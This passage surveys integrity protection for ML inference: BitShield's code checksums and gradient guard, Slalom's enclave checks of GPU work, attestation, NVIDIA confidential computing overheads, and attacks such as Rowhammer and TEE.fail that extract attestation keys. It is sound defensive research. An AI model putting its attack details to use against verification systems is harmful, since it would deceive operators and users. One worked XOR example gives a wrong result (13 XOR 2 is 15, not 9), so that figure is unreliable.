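Running the checker in a separate process protects its reference values as long as the operating system keeps the two processes apart, but it requires an extra copy of the data. The Rowhammer attack on GPU page tables described earlier can still reach every process on the machine. That attack can't reach a checker on a separate machine, but the operator then has to pay for the machine and send the data over a network.

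Neither arrangement protects the point where activations leave the model. The code that copies them still runs beside the model, so hostile software there could control what the checker receives. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, point out that runtime extensions that can read a model's arrays can often write to them too.

A replay like the one by Ong and colleagues depends less on the copying code, because hostile software would normally have to run the specified model on the text to produce matching fingerprints. This makes tampering harder but doesn't rule it out.

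### Secrets and signatures

A keyed hash and Freivalds' test both depend on a secret that an attacker must not learn. The operator has to keep it on another machine or in protected hardware, because a plug-in might be able to read one stored in the model's process. Using random numbers instead of ones adds little computation, only 4,096 multiplications per token for Llama 3's down-projection.

Software signing relies on the publisher being trustworthy. With measured software, the machine also hashes each program as it loads, and a remote user can compare the hashes with those of approved versions. Both methods take almost no time once the model is running, but like a file hash, they miss any change after loading, including a bit flip in the wrapper's own code.

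### BitShield: protecting the code of a check

Flipped bits in code are a particular danger for a model compiled into a stand-alone program, because the model's operations and its checks are then in the same file. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (*BITSHIELD*, 2025) flipped every bit in the code of 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the flips reduced a model to random guessing. A single flip can also disable an ordinary checksum comparison.

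The BitShield defence has two parts. The first calculates a checksum of the program's code before every layer and stops the program if the checksum has changed. The second, the semantic integrity guard, tests whether the model reached its prediction in a normal way. It calculates the gradient of the last layer's weights, which shows how they would have to change to turn the prediction into an even guess among all the classes. It then adds up the absolute values in the gradient.

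If the last layer is a matrix multiplication followed by softmax, that total simplifies to

$$\|g\|_1 = \Big(\sum_i |y_i - \tfrac1n|\Big)\Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)$$

where $y_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $n$ is the number of classes and $h_j$ are the activations entering the layer. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and activations (2, 1, 3), the total is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. For such a layer, the guard is a limit on the model's confidence multiplied by the size of its last activations.

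BitShield takes the normal range from the training images and widens it at each end by 30% of that end's distance from the average. If the totals ran from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the guard would accept any total from 1.1 to 11.5.

To protect the guard's code, BitShield scrambles some of the guard's numbers with the correct code checksum during compilation. At run time, it unscrambles them with a newly calculated checksum. Both steps use XOR, which flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. With a checksum of 6, the number 13 becomes 11, and applying 6 again restores 13. If altered code gives a checksum of 2, the result is 9, and errors like this should push the guard's total out of range. An attacker can't switch off this protection by disabling a single comparison.

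In 7,500 simulated attacks, BitShield prevented 97.51% from succeeding, but this is not its detection rate. The table shows what happened to them.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The attacker found no usable bits | 32.5% |
| BitShield detected the attack | 63.1% |
| The damage was too small to count | 1.9% |
| The attack succeeded | 2.5% |

BitShield detected 93% of the attempts in which the attacker found usable bits. Every successful attack changed weights rather than code, and attackers who planned around the guard succeeded in up to about 15% of their attempts on weights. With the 30% margin, the guard raised no false alarms on normal test images in the two models checked for false alarms.

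BitShield increased running time by 2.47% on average. The increase was 8.22% for a model with 1,000 classes, which has a larger last layer. A language model has far more possible output tokens, so an operator would need to measure the increase again.

The experiments used simulated flips and image classifiers running on a CPU. They left out flips in activations because the attacker in this study wants damage that lasts from one input to the next, so they don't show how well the guard would catch a momentary fault in an activation.

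### Slalom: an enclave that checks a GPU

A wrapper can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. There it can keep its secrets and reference values safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the software. The TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. A remote user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

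Early TEEs, called enclaves, were too small and slow for large networks. Intel's SGX enclaves had 128 MB of protected memory, while the image classifier VGG16 needed about 550 MB. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh's *Slalom* therefore left the matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU and used the enclave to check them.

Before service begins, Slalom converts the weights $W$ of each layer to whole numbers and does all arithmetic modulo a prime, which removes rounding from the test. The enclave draws a secret random vector $s$ and stores the product $Ws$. During service, it sends the layer's input $x$ to the GPU, which returns $y$ as the supposed value of $xW$. The enclave accepts $y$ only if

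$$y \cdot s = x \cdot (Ws)$$

It then applies the non-linear function itself and sends the result to the GPU as input to the next layer. For VGG16, these non-linear steps are only about 1.5% of the computation.

Each test takes one multiplication for every number in $x$ and $y$. The enclave needs the stored products instead of the full weights, which cuts the memory for VGG16 to 36 MB. Slalom runs the test twice per layer. A GPU that returns wrong results for a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

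Slalom can also hide the user's data from the GPU. The enclave adds a random vector $r$ to the input and later subtracts $rW$, which it calculated in advance, from the GPU's result. With the input (1, 2), a weight matrix $W$ with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and $r$ = (4, 1), the GPU receives only (5, 3) and returns (46, 54). Subtracting $rW$ = (27, 32) leaves (19, 22), the correct output. The enclave uses each random vector only once.

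Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as an enclave working alone, or 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the data. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom was at least 60% slower than the GPU. Converting the weights to whole numbers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Because this conversion changes the model's numbers, Slalom isn't an integrity wrapper in the strict sense.

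*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used an enclave for a narrower check. The device's maker fine-tunes a model so that some of its weights contain a secret code. The enclave reads the code when the model starts and again at intervals, and stops the model if any bit is wrong. With one check per 100 images, DeepAttest added 7.2% to the running time on a CPU and 4.4% on a simulated GPU with its own TEE. It detects replaced models and damage to the weights that contain the code, but it doesn't examine activations, and embedding the code changes the weights.

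### Why the split is harder for transformers

Slalom's approach works poorly for attention. Softmax is non-linear, so the TEE would have to receive every attention score, process it and send it back. For a 6,000-token prompt, one layer of the small Llama 3 has about 1.15 billion scores.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, propose a successor called VeriAttn. It runs all of attention on the GPU, including softmax, while the TEE verifies the matrix products and the exponentials. The TEE checks one part while the GPU works on another. When the KV cache is too large for the GPU, the TEE computes some of the attention itself instead of sending all the stored keys and values to the GPU.

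The researchers tested VeriAttn on Intel TDX, a newer TEE that protects a whole virtual machine and has far more memory than SGX. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a Slalom-style split for prompts of 6,000 tokens. For answers of 10,000 tokens, the split was slower than keeping the protected computation entirely in the TEE. VeriAttn generated each token 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast as the split and 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the TEE alone.

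A system that uses a TEE doesn't necessarily check the GPU's work. *SpliTEE* (2026) builds on Slalom to keep a language model's inputs private, but it omits Slalom's integrity test and assumes that the GPU computes correctly. It also replaces Slalom's way of hiding data with one based on random noise, which saved almost five seconds when generating 800 tokens.

### GPU confidential computing

Newer GPUs can join the TEE, so the operator no longer has to split the model. NVIDIA introduced this feature, called confidential computing, with the H100. NVIDIA's documentation omits many details, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the system works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

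The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. Each GPU has a factory-installed identity key and produces a signed report with hashes of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine compares those hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. The CPU and GPU then agree on keys to protect the data they exchange, and a firewall blocks the host computer from accessing the GPU's protected memory.

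The CPU provides a similar report on the software in the virtual machine at launch. If the wrapper is part of that software, a remote user can confirm that the operator loaded it.

The performance loss depends heavily on the setup. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4–8% on the H100, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger losses of 11.5–20.2% with many simultaneous requests.

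The newer B200 can do better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

| Setup on the B200 | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard SGLang without CUDA graphs | 35–39% |
| One GPU, CUDA graphs and patched software | Under 1% |
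| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from starting operations on the GPU. Protection increased the time for each kernel launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds because the CPU has to send the command over an encrypted channel. A synthetic decode step with 181 launches took 2.41 times as long with protection when the CPU started each kernel separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in one CUDA graph.

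A PyTorch hook that forces the engine to give up CUDA graphs therefore adds even more overhead in this mode. Copying activations to the CPU is also slower, at about 10 GB per second, so the 268 MB from the earlier example would take about 27 milliseconds instead of 4. Confidential computing thus strengthens the case for calculating checksums on the GPU and exporting only the results.

### What confidential computing leaves exposed

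The boundary surrounds the whole virtual machine, so it doesn't separate the wrapper from a hostile plug-in inside. The launch report doesn't cover what the software does after launch. An attested GPU can still multiply incorrectly, so the operator needs checksums or replays to catch processor errors.

Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands from the CPU but left some control data unprotected, which could let a hostile host disrupt the order of commands. They couldn't assess the main path for GPU programs, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. They reported their findings to the company.

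Physical access is a more serious problem. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted secret attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server with equipment costing less than $1,000. With these keys, they could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a model with no TEE protection. They also attacked AMD's equivalent of Intel's technology.

A quick fix is unlikely. Intel told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption in current processors. AMD doesn't plan a fix either, because its technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

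The sources also disagree about what the hardware protects. Asad and Grunseid write that it detects changes to a confidential virtual machine's memory, including the replacement of current data with an older copy. Chuang's group says that manufacturers removed integrity and replay protection from memory encryption when they moved TEEs to large servers. The Chuang group's account is better evidence on this point, because Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security guarantees.

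How well a TEE protects a wrapper depends on who has access to the machine. In a well-guarded data centre, it gives useful protection against hostile software and other customers. It is much less reliable when a stranger rents out a computer at home, because that person has both physical access and a reason to cheat. Some services now try to verify that a machine is in a secure location, or accept only particular processors. A customer can also ask another party to replay the answers, a check that doesn't depend on the provider's hardware keys.

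### The privacy of recorded activations

Recorded activations can reveal what a user wrote. A token's residual stream starts as its row in the embedding matrix, so anyone with an open model's weights and a log of these first vectors can match each vector to its row and recover the prompt.

Deeper activations mix information from several tokens, so a simple lookup no longer works. But they still depend on the text, so someone with the same model can run a guessed text and check whether the activations match. Even a short fingerprint can help confirm a guess. Zhang and colleagues list access to embeddings as a way for outsiders to reconstruct data.

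The risk grows with the amount of detail a wrapper keeps. The request numbers that DMI-Lib attaches to its arrays help an operator trace a fault, but they also link the data to a particular request. One total per vector reveals far less than the full array, so an operator could save full arrays only for the few requests that raise an alarm.

Exporting activations can also undo the privacy that confidential computing provides. The GPU encrypts data it sends to the virtual machine, but that protection ends if the wrapper writes the activations to an ordinary database outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling in confidential computing mode to prevent a similar leak. The wrapper should encrypt its records before they leave the virtual machine and keep the key away from the database.

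Operators should protect stored activations, keys and values, including backups, at least as carefully as the prompts themselves. That means limiting who can read them and deleting them once the time for a replay or a dispute has passed. A replay by another party also creates a privacy problem, because the verifier normally receives the full prompt and answer.
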